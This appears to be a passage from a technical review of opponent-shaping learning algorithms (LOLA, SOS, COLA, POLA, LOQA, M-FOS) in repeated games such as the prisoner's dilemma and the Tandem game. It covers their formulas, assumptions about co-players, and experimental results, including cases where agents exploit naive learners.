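*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game in which a proposer divides 10 dollars either fairly (5 each) or unfairly (8 for itself and 2 for the responder). The responder always accepts a fair offer. If it rejects an unfair one, both get nothing. A responder that follows its own gradient becomes ever more willing to accept, even if it forecasts the proposer's next step, because 2 dollars are better than none. But the proposer gains from unfair offers only if the responder accepts more than five eighths of them.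 A responder that takes into account its influence on the proposer can therefore learn to accept less often, which pushes the proposer toward fair offers. Shaping, like learning, can thus look like a change of aims. An observer who saw the responder begin to reject unfair offers might suspect spite, although it still cares only about its own payoff.

### The LOLA update

LOLA is the best-known method for calculating this influence. In its exact form, agent A knows both agents' parameters and payoffs. The parameters are θ_A and θ_B, the values are V_A and V_B, and ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients with respect to each agent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues derive LOLA in four steps.

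1. A assumes that B will take one naive gradient step, Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B. The factor η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that A attributes to B. B's real step size may be different.
2. A aims for a high value after that step instead of before it, so it maximizes V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B).
3. For a small step, this is approximately V_A + Δθ_B · ∇_B V_A. The second part is the distance B moves multiplied by how much A benefits from such a move.
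4. A takes the gradient of this sum with respect to its own parameters. The first part gives the ordinary naive gradient. The second part is a product in which both factors depend on θ_A, so it gives two terms.

Hutter calls these two terms "anticipate" and "shape". The methods differ in which of them they keep.

| Term | Formula | Methods that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∇_A V_A | all |
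| Anticipate | η ∇_B V_B · ∇_A∇_B V_A | Zhang and Lesser, Hutter |
| Shape | η ∇_B V_A · ∇_A∇_B V_B | Foerster and colleagues, Hutter |

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipating term, which leaves this update:

θ_A (new) = θ_A + δ ∇_A V_A + δη ∇_B V_A · ∇_A∇_B V_B

The last term contains ∇_B V_A, which is how much A gains if B's parameters change, and ∇_A∇_B V_B, which is how much B's incentive to change them depends on A's policy. The term is large when B's behavior strongly affects A's gains and A's policy strongly affects B's incentive to change that behavior.

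In the invented example from earlier, A repays cooperation with probability p and forgives defection with probability f, while B cooperates with probability y. B's payoff rises with y at the rate 2(p − f) − 1. This rate rises by 2 per unit of p and falls by 2 per unit of f. A gains 2 − (p − f) per unit of y, so the shaping term is 2η(2 − p + f) for p and −2η(2 − p + f) for f. The naive gradients are −y for p and −(1 − y) for f, because A saves a point each time it withholds cooperation. At the example's starting values of p = 1, f = 0.6 and y = 0.9, the combined effects on p and f are as follows.

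| Look-ahead rate η | Pull on repaying cooperation | Pull on forgiving defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive A) | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | +0.7 | −1.7 |

A naive A would stop repaying B's cooperation, and B would then have no reason to cooperate. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5, A keeps repaying cooperation and quickly becomes less forgiving, moving toward tit-for-tat. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, which was B's real step size in the example, A still drifts toward defection, only more slowly. One small step by B benefits A very little. Hutter notes that choosing a look-ahead rate well above the co-player's real step size amounts to looking several of its steps ahead. A rate that doesn't match the real step size can therefore be a sensible choice.

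### Learning from sampled play

In most games, nobody can write down the value of a pair of policies as a formula, so Foerster and colleagues also derived an estimate from recorded games. For each move in the record, one can compute the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to change the player's parameters to make that move more likely. Call it sᴬ for A's move in a given round and sᴮ for B's. The estimate of ∇_A∇_B V_B is then the average, over many games, of

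Σₜ γᵗ × (B's reward in round t) × (sum of sᴬ up to t) × (sum of sᴮ up to t)

The formula attributes reward to combinations of moves. Suppose B cooperates, A repays the cooperation in the next round, and B's reward there is better than usual. This raises the estimated benefit to B of cooperating with an A that repays. In any single game, B's better reward may be a coincidence, but coincidences cancel out over many games. Foerster and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average. They used batches of 4,000 games and changed policies only between batches.

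The forecast of B's step is still an idealization. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out that even an improved later version of LOLA assumes the naive learner takes the exact gradient step, whereas a learner that relies on sampled games takes a partly random one.

In a third version, A has no access to B's parameters. A instead uses the parameters that make B's observed moves most probable, and repeatedly refits this estimate to the most recent moves because B keeps changing. A infers only B's current policy, and the version still assumes what B's payoffs are and that B takes naive gradient steps to increase them.

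### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues trained fifty pairs of each kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so a pair's average payoff depends only on how often it cooperates. The last column gives the cooperation rate calculated from that payoff.

| Pair | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Payoff per round | Implied cooperation |
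|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 2% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 94% |
| Naive, sampled play | 20.0% | −1.98 | 2% |
| LOLA, sampled play | 66.4% | −1.17 | 83% |

The tit-for-tat figures are probabilities averaged over the fifty runs. They do not mean that one naive pair in five learned to reciprocate, which would be inconsistent with 2 percent cooperation. The LOLA agents did reciprocate in most runs.

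In repeated matching pennies, naive learners with exact gradients never converged, while LOLA agents played the equilibrium of half heads and half tails with probability 98.8 percent. LOLA also earned the highest average return in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against several older learning algorithms. Some of these do not follow the gradient rule that LOLA assumes, such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. LOLA could therefore still earn good returns when its assumption was somewhat wrong.

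A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can reach, they average zero points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, but this share fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer each other's policies. Since an agent that ignores color would get about 50 percent, most of the gain was lost. Foerster and colleagues attributed the drop to errors in the inferred parameters. Many different sets of network weights produce the same behavior, so an agent can't determine the other's actual weights by observing it.

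*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, describes the researchers' surprise that LOLA agents had rediscovered tit-for-tat, which nobody had programmed into them. The 2017 results are now mainly of historical interest because later work found the method fragile. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reproduced the prisoner's dilemma result for policies stored as a table of five numbers. When a neural network represented the policy, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection, especially if the benefit of cooperating was low. It failed completely when the table's entries underwent a reversible change of coordinates, although the agents could still express exactly the same policies.

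A gradient step depends on how an agent stores its policy. Suppose B cooperates with probability 0.9. If B stores the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1) instead of the probability itself, a gradient step with the same learning rate changes the probability less than a hundredth as much. Two versions of B can therefore make the same moves and have the same aims but learn at very different speeds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that LOLA is ill-specified when A has to infer B's policy, because the record of moves is compatible with many different next steps. Agents using their own method, which penalizes changes in behavior instead of changes in parameters, cooperated more reliably. In their version of the Coin Game, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect, though Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the original result.

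Researchers still use LOLA with an inferred policy as a baseline. It had the second-highest score of nine methods in a prisoner's dilemma tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. In some games, this leaves both worse off than two naive learners would be.

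### Exploiting a naive learner

A LOLA agent's assumption about its co-player's learning rule is correct when the co-player is a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also ran this pairing, again with exact gradients.

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Both sides do better than two naive learners, with the LOLA agent gaining 0.71 points per round and the naive one 0.45. The payoffs imply that the naive learner cooperated in about 63 percent of rounds and the LOLA agent in about 55 percent. The LOLA agent wasn't simply playing tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player never outscores its co-player by more than the result of a single round. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner".

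Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which assumes that its co-player is a LOLA agent. Against a naive learner, it earned −1.46, less than the −1.28 earned by the simpler LOLA agent, which correctly assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. The more sophisticated agent was therefore no better at exploiting its co-player.

The invented example shows how far exploitation can go. Suppose A repays cooperation with probability 0.6 and answers every defection with defection. B's payoff rises with its cooperation at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = +0.2, so a naive B learns to cooperate in every round. A cooperates in 60 percent of rounds, which gives A a payoff of −0.6 and B −1.8. Both would get −2 under mutual defection, so A gains 1.4 points through this extortion and B gains 0.2. With a probability barely above 0.5, A would get almost −0.5 and B almost −2. The extortion works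 because B does not extort in return.

A can arrive at this policy without planning to exploit anyone. Once B cooperates fully and A has stopped forgiving, the naive pull on p, A's probability of repaying cooperation, is −1, and the shaping pull is 2η(2 − p), where η is the look-ahead rate. The two balance at p = 2 − 1/(2η). If η is 0.5 or more, A repays every cooperative move. If η is about 0.36, A settles at p = 0.6. If η is below one third, A repays so little that B no longer cooperates fully. How fairly A treats B therefore depends on η, which was meant to describe how fast B learns.

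Later methods produced harsher exploitation. Lee and colleagues trained an agent that uses only its own experience and payoffs during play. Over fifty matches of twenty rounds against a naive learner, the agent raised the learner's cooperation from about half of the rounds to 92.9 percent, while its own cooperation fell to 16.4 percent. So in at least three quarters of the final rounds, the learner cooperated and received nothing. The agent did this by continually changing its policy. When Lee and colleagues froze its final policy and had naive learners play against it from the start, the learners cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the final policy alone does not show how the original learner came to cooperate.

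### Cooperation without understanding

If researchers replaced a pair of naive learners with the extorting A and the naive B, the average rate of cooperation would rise from about zero to 80 percent. More accurate inference about the other agent's aims would not explain this increase, because neither agent makes such inferences. A's LOLA update takes B's aims as given, and B treats A as fixed without modeling its aims.

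A more thoughtful B could easily misjudge A. B cooperates every time and sees a defection in 40 percent of rounds, but a well-meaning partner whose attempts to cooperate failed 40 percent of the time would produce the same record. Cooperation would stay high if B mistook A for a clumsy partner, but would fall if B recognized the extortion and refused to accept it.

In related simulations, Taiji and Ikegami report cooperation that rested on error. Players modeled each other with finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states, and stopped learning once their models were nearly perfect. Several cooperative outcomes then became stable, some through what Taiji and Ikegami call "mutual misunderstanding". Both players would have had to keep learning to discover their errors, and continued learning had ended in defection in the simulations with Bob and Alice.

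LOLA assumes that every change in a co-player's policy is learning under unchanged aims, so a LOLA agent cannot mistake learning for betrayal, but it also cannot recognize betrayal. In the invented example, A could tell a harmless B from a spiteful one by cutting its own forgiveness to 0.2 and watching whether B's cooperation rose. If A were a LOLA agent, it would forecast a rise after making the same cut, but no term in the LOLA update compares that forecast with what B does. If B's cooperation fell instead, A would take B's new policy as its starting point and again forecast that B will cooperate more.

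## Simulations in which the assumed learning rule is wrong

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) constructed a simpler game in which it leaves both agents worse off than two naive learners.

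### Two riders who expect each other to yield

In the Tandem game, two riders sit on one bicycle facing opposite directions. Rider 1 puts force x into the pedals and rider 2 puts in force y, where a negative number means pedaling backwards. Each tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalizes the riders for working against each other. The other term gives each rider 2 points per unit of forward pedaling force. Let s = x + y be their combined push.

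Rider 1's loss changes with x at the rate 2s − 2, and rider 2's loss changes with y at the same rate, so two naive learners stop at s = 1. If they contribute equally, each has a loss of s² − s, which is 0 at that point. Each would do better if both eased off. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that the best equal outcome is s = 0.5, with a loss of −0.25 each.

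Now suppose both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of η. Rider 1 assumes that rider 2 is about to change y by −η(2s − 2). Each extra unit of x would lower that change by 2η, and each unit by which y falls would reduce rider 1's loss by about 2s points. Increasing x therefore seems to reduce rider 1's loss by an extra 4ηs points per unit. Rider 1 stops increasing x only when 2s − 2 = 4ηs, which gives s = 1/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, the riders settle at s = 1.25 with a loss of 0.3125 each.

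That is the original LOLA update. Letcher and colleagues kept the anticipating term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped, and their riders settle at s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At the same rate, η = 0.1, s is 4/3 and each rider's loss is 4/9, which matches the average over their 300 training runs. At a rate of 0.2, each rider's loss is 6. Letcher and colleagues state that LOLA settles on worse losses at any rate, but the riders settle only at rates below 1/4.

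The assumption helps rider 1 when it is true. Suppose rider 1 uses the original LOLA update, rider 2 is a naive learner, and both have a step size of 0.1. The combined push levels off at 1.11. After that, rider 1 pushes 0.022 harder at every step and rider 2 eases off by the same amount, exactly as rider 1 forecast. Rider 1's loss keeps falling and rider 2's keeps rising, without limit.

Two LOLA riders that have settled at s = 1.25 also predict, at every step, that the other will ease off by 0.05 at the next one, but neither moves. LOLA does not include a check of these predictions against what the other rider did.

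An agent that did check its forecasts could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose rider 1 kept assuming that rider 2 was a naive learner and tried to infer rider 2's aims from its behavior. A naive learner would stand still at s = 1.25 only if pedaling forwards were worth 2.5 points per unit to it instead of 2. Rider 1 would therefore conclude that rider 2 was greedier than it first thought, even though its first estimate of rider 2's aims was correct. Rider 1 is actually wrong about rider 2's depth of reasoning, because it assumes that rider 2 does not model it in return.

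This inference is only arithmetic on the game's formulas. "Arrogant" is Letcher and colleagues' own description of the pair's behavior, and their experiment recorded losses and the strength of the shaping term. Each rider has access to the other's losses and never estimates them.

### Limiting the shaping term

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the assumption that the co-player is a naive learner but limits how much an agent acts on it. They start from Zhang and Lesser's method of forecasting without influence, which they call LookAhead, and add the shaping term multiplied by a weight p between 0 and 1. SOS is the same as LOLA when p = 1 and LookAhead when p = 0. At every step, two rules each give a value for p, and SOS uses the smaller one.

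1. If the shaping term points in broadly the same direction as the LookAhead step, p is 1. If it points against that step, SOS lowers p until shaping cancels no more than a chosen fraction of it, such as half.
2. When the naive gradients become small, p equals their squared length, so shaping fades out as the agents approach a point where naive learners would stop.

At LOLA's resting point of s = 4/3, the LookAhead step and the shaping term cancel. SOS halves the shaping term there, leaving half of the LookAhead step uncancelled, so the riders reduce s toward 1. Their losses averaged zero over 300 runs. SOS agents also learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma about as well as LOLA agents did, while LookAhead agents mostly defected.

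Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. At a fixed point, every agent's own gradient is zero. The point is stable if, after a small displacement in any direction, gradient steps don't tend, on balance, to carry the agents further away. They also prove that, with small steps, SOS can settle only at a fixed point.

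The proof of convergence requires the game's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible at the fixed point. The Tandem game fails this condition because it has a line of fixed points, so the support for SOS in that game comes mainly from the 300 runs. Convergence also depends on step size. *COLA* proves that in the game with losses xy and −xy, both LOLA and SOS move further and further from the equilibrium when the rate exceeds 1.

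SOS does not correct the false belief that the other player is a naive learner, so two SOS players still forecast each other's updates incorrectly while they are learning. But they converge to a point where naive learners would also stop, and there each correctly predicts that the other will not change.

### Adding depth

Another response is to assume a more sophisticated co-player. Higher-order LOLA does this one level at a time, from naive learners (order 0) and LOLA agents (order 1) to the second-order agents of Foerster and colleagues and beyond. If hₙ is the step taken by an agent of order n, and α serves as both the step size and the look-ahead rate, agent 1's next order is

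hₙ₊₁ = −α × gradient of L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + the co-player's hₙ)

Two agents of the same order still misjudge each other, because each assumes the other is one order lower. The rate determines whether the error shrinks as the order rises. The table applies the formula to two riders who start with x = y = 0.

| Order | Each rider's first step, rate 0.1 | Each rider's first step, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.200 | 2 |
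| 1 (LOLA) | 0.168 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 30 |

At a rate of 0.1, order-3 agents predict almost exactly the step they observe. At a rate of 1, they predict a step of 14 but observe a step of 30, and each additional order roughly doubles this gap.

If the steps do converge as the order rises, and the way they depend on the parameters converges too, the limit is consistent. Consistency means that each agent's assumption about the other's update matches the update that the other makes. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates, they must satisfy both of these equations for every pair of policies:

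f₁ = −α × gradient of L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) with respect to θ₁

f₂ = −α × gradient of L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂) with respect to θ₂

*COLA* introduces Consistent LOLA, which searches for such updates directly. Two neural networks each take both agents' parameters as input and output one agent's update. Training draws random pairs of policies, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation and adjusts the networks to shrink it. The trained networks then serve as the agents' learning rules. The method requires full knowledge of both agents' losses and parameters.

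The gap is also a measure of inconsistency for the older methods. These are the average squared gaps in the Tandem game:

| Rate | LOLA | Third order | Sixth order | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | about 0 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | about 0 |

The third-order column appears to be mislabeled, because the formula in the paper's appendix gives 512 for the second order and 2,048 for the third at a rate of 1. Either way, more depth improves results at a rate of 0.1 and makes them far worse at a rate of 1, while the learned updates are consistent at both.

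Of the quantities measured in these simulations, this gap comes closest to measuring false expectations. It shows how far an agent's assumption about the other's next step is from a correct one. It does not include mistakes about the other's aims, because both agents know both losses from the start.

### Correct forecasts and the same arrogance

*COLA* proves that consistent agents can leave the stable fixed points at s = 1 in the Tandem game, contrary to Letcher's suggestion that LOLA agents leave stable fixed points because of inconsistency. At a rate of 1, one consistent pair of updates is −2(s + 1) for each rider, so at s = 1 both riders change their force by −4. Whatever the rate, consistent updates that are linear in x and y keep the riders in place at no more than one of the game's stable fixed points.

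The consequences are easiest to compare at a rate of 0.1. The exact LOLA row applies to riders who, like consistent riders, calculate the full effect of the co-player's step instead of using the usual approximation.

| Riders | Combined push | Loss each |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Consistent | 1.17 | 0.20 |

Consistency removes about half of the harm. At s = 1.17, each rider correctly forecasts that the other will not move, so the remaining loss can't come from a wrong forecast of the co-player's next step. Each rider pushes because it correctly believes that how hard it pushes affects the other's update, and both act on that belief at once.

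One inaccurate assumption remains, which Letcher and colleagues had already pointed out for LOLA. An agent that shapes its co-player can be right about how the co-player responds and still be wrong about the timing. It calculates as if the co-player's step would respond to the change the agent is making at that moment, but both agents update simultaneously, so the co-player sees the change only afterwards.

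More than one learning rule can be consistent. In the Tandem game at a rate of 1, the updates are also consistent if each rider uses −½(s − 2). If one rider learned the first rule and its partner learned this one, then at s = 0 the first rider would predict that its partner changes by −2, but the partner would change by +1. COLA avoids this problem by training both networks together, and repeated training runs produced similar rules. Two agents trained separately would not be guaranteed to learn matching rules.

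The results in other games are mixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents do not find tit-for-tat as LOLA agents do. At a high look-ahead rate, they learn a noisier policy that somewhat resembles it, and their total payoff is close to the best possible. This is weak evidence about consistent agents, because the learned updates were not very consistent in that game. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, where all the methods learned to defect, the updates' average gap was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA.

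In the game where a proposer divides 10 dollars, COLA was the only method tested that reliably led to the fair split at a high look-ahead rate. At low rates, every method led to the unfair split.

Not every failure comes from the assumed learning rule, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head toward each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 point and the other gains 1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 100 if neither does. At high look-ahead rates, agents using the usual approximate version of LOLA crashed, and so did SOS agents. Exact LOLA agents swerved even though they make the same assumption about their co-player, so the approximation accounts for the difference, rather than a mistaken expectation that the other driver would yield.

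### The wrong speed

An agent can identify the co-player's learning rule correctly and still misjudge how fast the co-player learns. The experiments in *COLA* don't isolate this error, because the look-ahead rate always equals the co-player's real learning rate, even in comparisons of high and low rates.

To see the effect of a mismatch in the Tandem game, suppose rider 2 is a naive learner with an actual step size of 0.1. Rider 1 uses original LOLA and learns with the same step size, but makes different assumptions about rider 2. The figures describe the steps after the combined push has leveled off.

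| Rate that rider 1 assumes | Forecast change in y | Actual change in y | Change in rider 1's loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.044 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

With the wrong rate, rider 1 expects rider 2 to yield five times as fast as it does. If rider 1 trusted its assumed rate and tried to infer rider 2's aims from the slow response, it would conclude that pedaling forwards was worth 3.6 points per unit to rider 2 instead of 2, and would mistake an ordinary learner for a stubborn one. If rider 1 assumed too low a rate, rider 2 would seem more accommodating than it is. Yet the wrong rate makes rider 1's loss fall nine times as fast, so an agent that tuned its look-ahead rate for the best results would move away from the correct value and never discover the error from its results.

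Speed is also hard to define, as the earlier example of probabilities and log-odds showed. The method that Zhao and colleagues designed to avoid this difficulty, proximal LOLA or POLA, solves one problem inside another:

- The agent chooses the new policy that minimizes its own loss after the co-player's expected response, plus a penalty for changing its own behavior.
- The expected response is the policy that minimizes the co-player's loss given the agent's new policy, plus a penalty for changing the co-player's behavior.

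Both problems depend only on behavior, so two policies that behave identically lead to identical updates, as long as each problem has a single best solution. The method therefore works with any internal representation of an inferred policy. Exact solutions are usually impractical to compute, so the agents in the experiments approximate them with many small gradient steps.

POLA agents almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma where they could remember the entire history. They did about as well when they had to infer each other's policies from observed moves. In the Coin Game, they were slightly less cooperative when they had to infer policies.

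POLA still needs a value for the penalty on the co-player's changes. A low penalty describes a co-player that changes its behavior quickly, and a high one describes a slower co-player. An agent that uses the wrong penalty will misjudge the co-player's speed, much as a LOLA agent does with the wrong look-ahead rate. POLA makes the meaning of the rate unambiguous, but the agent still doesn't know its true value. POLA is also inconsistent, since each agent assumes that the other does no shaping. COLA's updates are consistent but, unlike POLA's, depend on how the policies are parameterized.

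Zhao and colleagues also paired trained POLA agents with a program that always defects. The agents defected with high probability, so their cooperation had been conditional. The program is a poor match for any learner model because it doesn't learn, but the agents had already finished training when they met it. The test therefore shows how their final policies respond to defection, but not what a POLA agent would forecast while learning alongside a co-player that never changes.

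### Replacing the gradient step

All the methods so far assume that the co-player improves its policy by small steps from its current position. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, drop this assumption. Their agents assume that the co-player already chooses its actions according to what each is worth. If Q(b) is the total future reward that the co-player can expect after action b, the assumed probability of that action is

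exp(Q(b)) / sum of exp(Q) over all its actions

An agent can influence Q through its own policy. If it starts to punish defection, defection becomes worth less to the co-player, so the formula gives a lower probability of defecting. LOQA estimates Q from recorded play. When a round has gone well for the agent, LOQA makes the agent's own action more likely, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and also adjusts the agent's policy so that the co-player's action becomes more likely. It needs much less computation than POLA because it never has to calculate a learning step for the co-player.

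The invented example of A and B shows how the agents' expectations differ. When A forgave defection with probability 0.6, B lost a net 0.2 points for an extra act of cooperation. Under the LOQA assumption, B should cooperate in 45 percent of rounds. B was actually a gradient learner, and its cooperation fell from 90 to 70 percent while A's policy stayed the same.

Suppose A used the LOQA formula to infer B's aims from this record. To explain 90 percent cooperation, A would have to assume that B got a private satisfaction worth about 2.4 points from each cooperative act. At 70 percent, the figure would be about 1.0. A would conclude that B's goodwill had fallen by more than half, although B's aims never changed. Under the formula, B's behavior stays the same as long as A's policy does, so A could not attribute a gradual slide to learning and would mistake it for betrayal, just as A could with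 a fixed-policy model.

The formula also contains an implicit equivalent of the look-ahead rate. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would leave B's interests the same but lower the predicted rate of cooperation from 45 to 12 percent. An agent therefore has to know both what its co-player wants and how sharply the co-player responds to differences in reward.

Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape co-players that do not act on such values. Even two LOQA agents fit the assumption only approximately, because each uses the formula to model the other but chooses its own actions with a separate policy network. Two LOLA agents also model each other with a rule that neither follows.

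Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA agents in a Coin Game league on a three-by-three grid. The other players were POLA agents, agents trained with M-FOS (a method that learns how to shape co-players instead of assuming their learning rule), and programs that always cooperate or always defect. LOQA agents earned about 0.3 points per step with each other, close to the 0.35 earned by two programs that always cooperate. Against programs that always defect, LOQA agents lost 0.05 points per step and POLA agents lost 0.03.

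LOQA's advantage was much greater on larger grids. All its runs met the strictest performance threshold on grids up to six by six, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than three by three. Aghajohari and colleagues set that threshold with LOQA's high returns on large grids in mind, so the size of the contrast partly reflects their choice. The league has the same limitation as the POLA test, because it paired agents that had finished training and recorded their rewards. It shows that LOQA produces policies that perform well against unfamiliar co-players, but it provides little evidence about whether LOQA's model of those co-players was accurate.

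Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced later in 2024, keeps LOQA's assumption about how the co-player chooses but simplifies the calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average option. The method makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit the co-player when the interaction has recently gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt the co-player when it has gone worse. This form of reciprocity requires only estimates of both sides' advantages. Because the method shares LOQA's assumption, it is no better at explaining a co-player whose behavior drifts while its rewards stay the same.

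The 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, in which LOLA came second, also ranked methods by payoff. The results do not show whether an agent could have told a slow learner from a hostile one.

### When the aim itself is learned

Preference-based opponent shaping (PBOS), introduced by Qiao and colleagues, lets the co-player's aims change, whereas every method above treats them as fixed. Agent 1 minimizes L₁ + c₁L₂ instead of L₁ alone, and agent 2 minimizes L₂ + c₂L₁. An agent with a positive weight c cares about the other's success, and one with a negative weight is hostile. The agents update their policies by SOS and update the weights more slowly.

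To choose its weight, each agent estimates how the other agent's weight responds to its own. If agent 2's weight has recently risen by half as much as agent 1's, agent 1 expects this ratio to continue. When the product of the weights reaches 1, the two agents' objectives are proportional to each other, so both agents prefer the same outcomes. In the Tandem game, when both agents have a weight of 1, they reach s = 0.5 and a loss of −0.25, which naive learners, LOLA agents and SOS agents all fail to reach.

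PBOS also deliberately assumes a wrong learning rule. When the agents update their weights, they treat each other's policy changes as naive gradient steps, although both use SOS. Qiao and colleagues justify this by showing that the difference is negligible for very small steps.

Learning in PBOS changes what an agent is trying to achieve, which is its more important feature for the question of misreading. A LOLA agent that met a PBOS agent would therefore miss a real change in goodwill. PBOS agents avoid this error with each other only because they have direct access to each other's losses and weights, so they never have to infer the change of aims from behavior.

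## Simulations in which the model of learning is itself learned

LOLA, POLA and LOQA each have a built-in assumption about how a co-player responds, and a co-player that responds differently can mislead all three. An agent can do without such an assumption if it has trained against enough learners. It plays against the same kind of learner throughout that learner's training, repeats this thousands of times, and learns by trial and error which early actions lead to high payoffs later.

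### Many updates as one long game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called M-FOS. It treats the whole course of a co-player's learning as a single game, the meta-game, in which each turn is an entire episode of the ordinary game.

- The meta-state is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last episode.
- The meta-action is the agent's choice of a policy for the next episode.
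- The meta-reward is the agent's payoff in that episode.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the meta-game has four steps.

1. Both agents start with random policies and play an episode.
2. The co-player changes its policy by its own learning rule.
3. Meanwhile, M-FOS feeds both agents' last policies into a neural network, which outputs M-FOS's next policy.
4. The agents play another episode, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the co-player has made 100 updates.

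After 100 episodes, a new co-player starts from another random policy. Training adjusts the network to raise the total payoff over all 100 episodes, with later ones counting slightly less. An M-FOS agent can therefore accept a loss in episode 3 for a gain in episode 60, while basic LOLA looks only one update ahead. M-FOS also doesn't need the co-player's payoffs or a formula for its updates.

This approach requires the co-player's learning rule to stay the same. If it does, the co-player is a part of the environment that reacts in a regular way, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. This is similar to the fixed-policy assumption, but on a longer time scale, because the co-player's policy can change as long as the rule for changing it is fixed.

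M-FOS models the co-player as a learner only in a loose sense. Its network outputs what to play next without explicitly forecasting the co-player's next policy or estimating the co-player's aims. Researchers can measure how well it plays, but they can't look up how it represents the co-player.

Listing every parameter of both policies is practical only in small games. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that the original method has two versions of the meta-state. In the version for larger games, the agent sees a record of the last episode's moves instead of the co-player's parameters. One network reads the record and passes a summary to another, which picks the moves. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this design with a method called Shaper, which uses a single network with a memory that lasts across episodes.

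### What M-FOS learned

Lu and colleagues trained a separate M-FOS agent for each kind of co-player. The average payoffs below are from the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 per round and mutual defection −2.

| Co-player | M-FOS's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than an agent that always defects, which never gets less than −2. No fixed policy could keep a learner below −2 for long, because the learner would eventually find that defecting gives it a higher payoff. M-FOS did it by continually changing its policy. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. Each of the learner's gradient steps improved its reply to a policy that M-FOS was about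 to drop. Judging from the payoffs, the naive learner cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds and M-FOS in about 40 percent.

Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with a co-player that is given M-FOS's next policy in advance and uses a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. Against this co-player, M-FOS earned −0.71 with a learned policy close to classic extortion, which ties the two players' payoffs together in a fixed proportion that favors the extortioner.

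The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better outcome for each pairing. The −0.73 in the table came from a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations of the network and keeps the best. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA, which is nearly full cooperation. M-FOS can therefore learn to exploit LOLA agents, but it doesn't do so reliably.

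Two M-FOS agents avoid the regress in which each needs a formula for the other's update, because neither uses one. But two agents learning at once can still end up almost anywhere, depending on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing M-FOS agents only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Most of the final policies were close to tit-for-tat.

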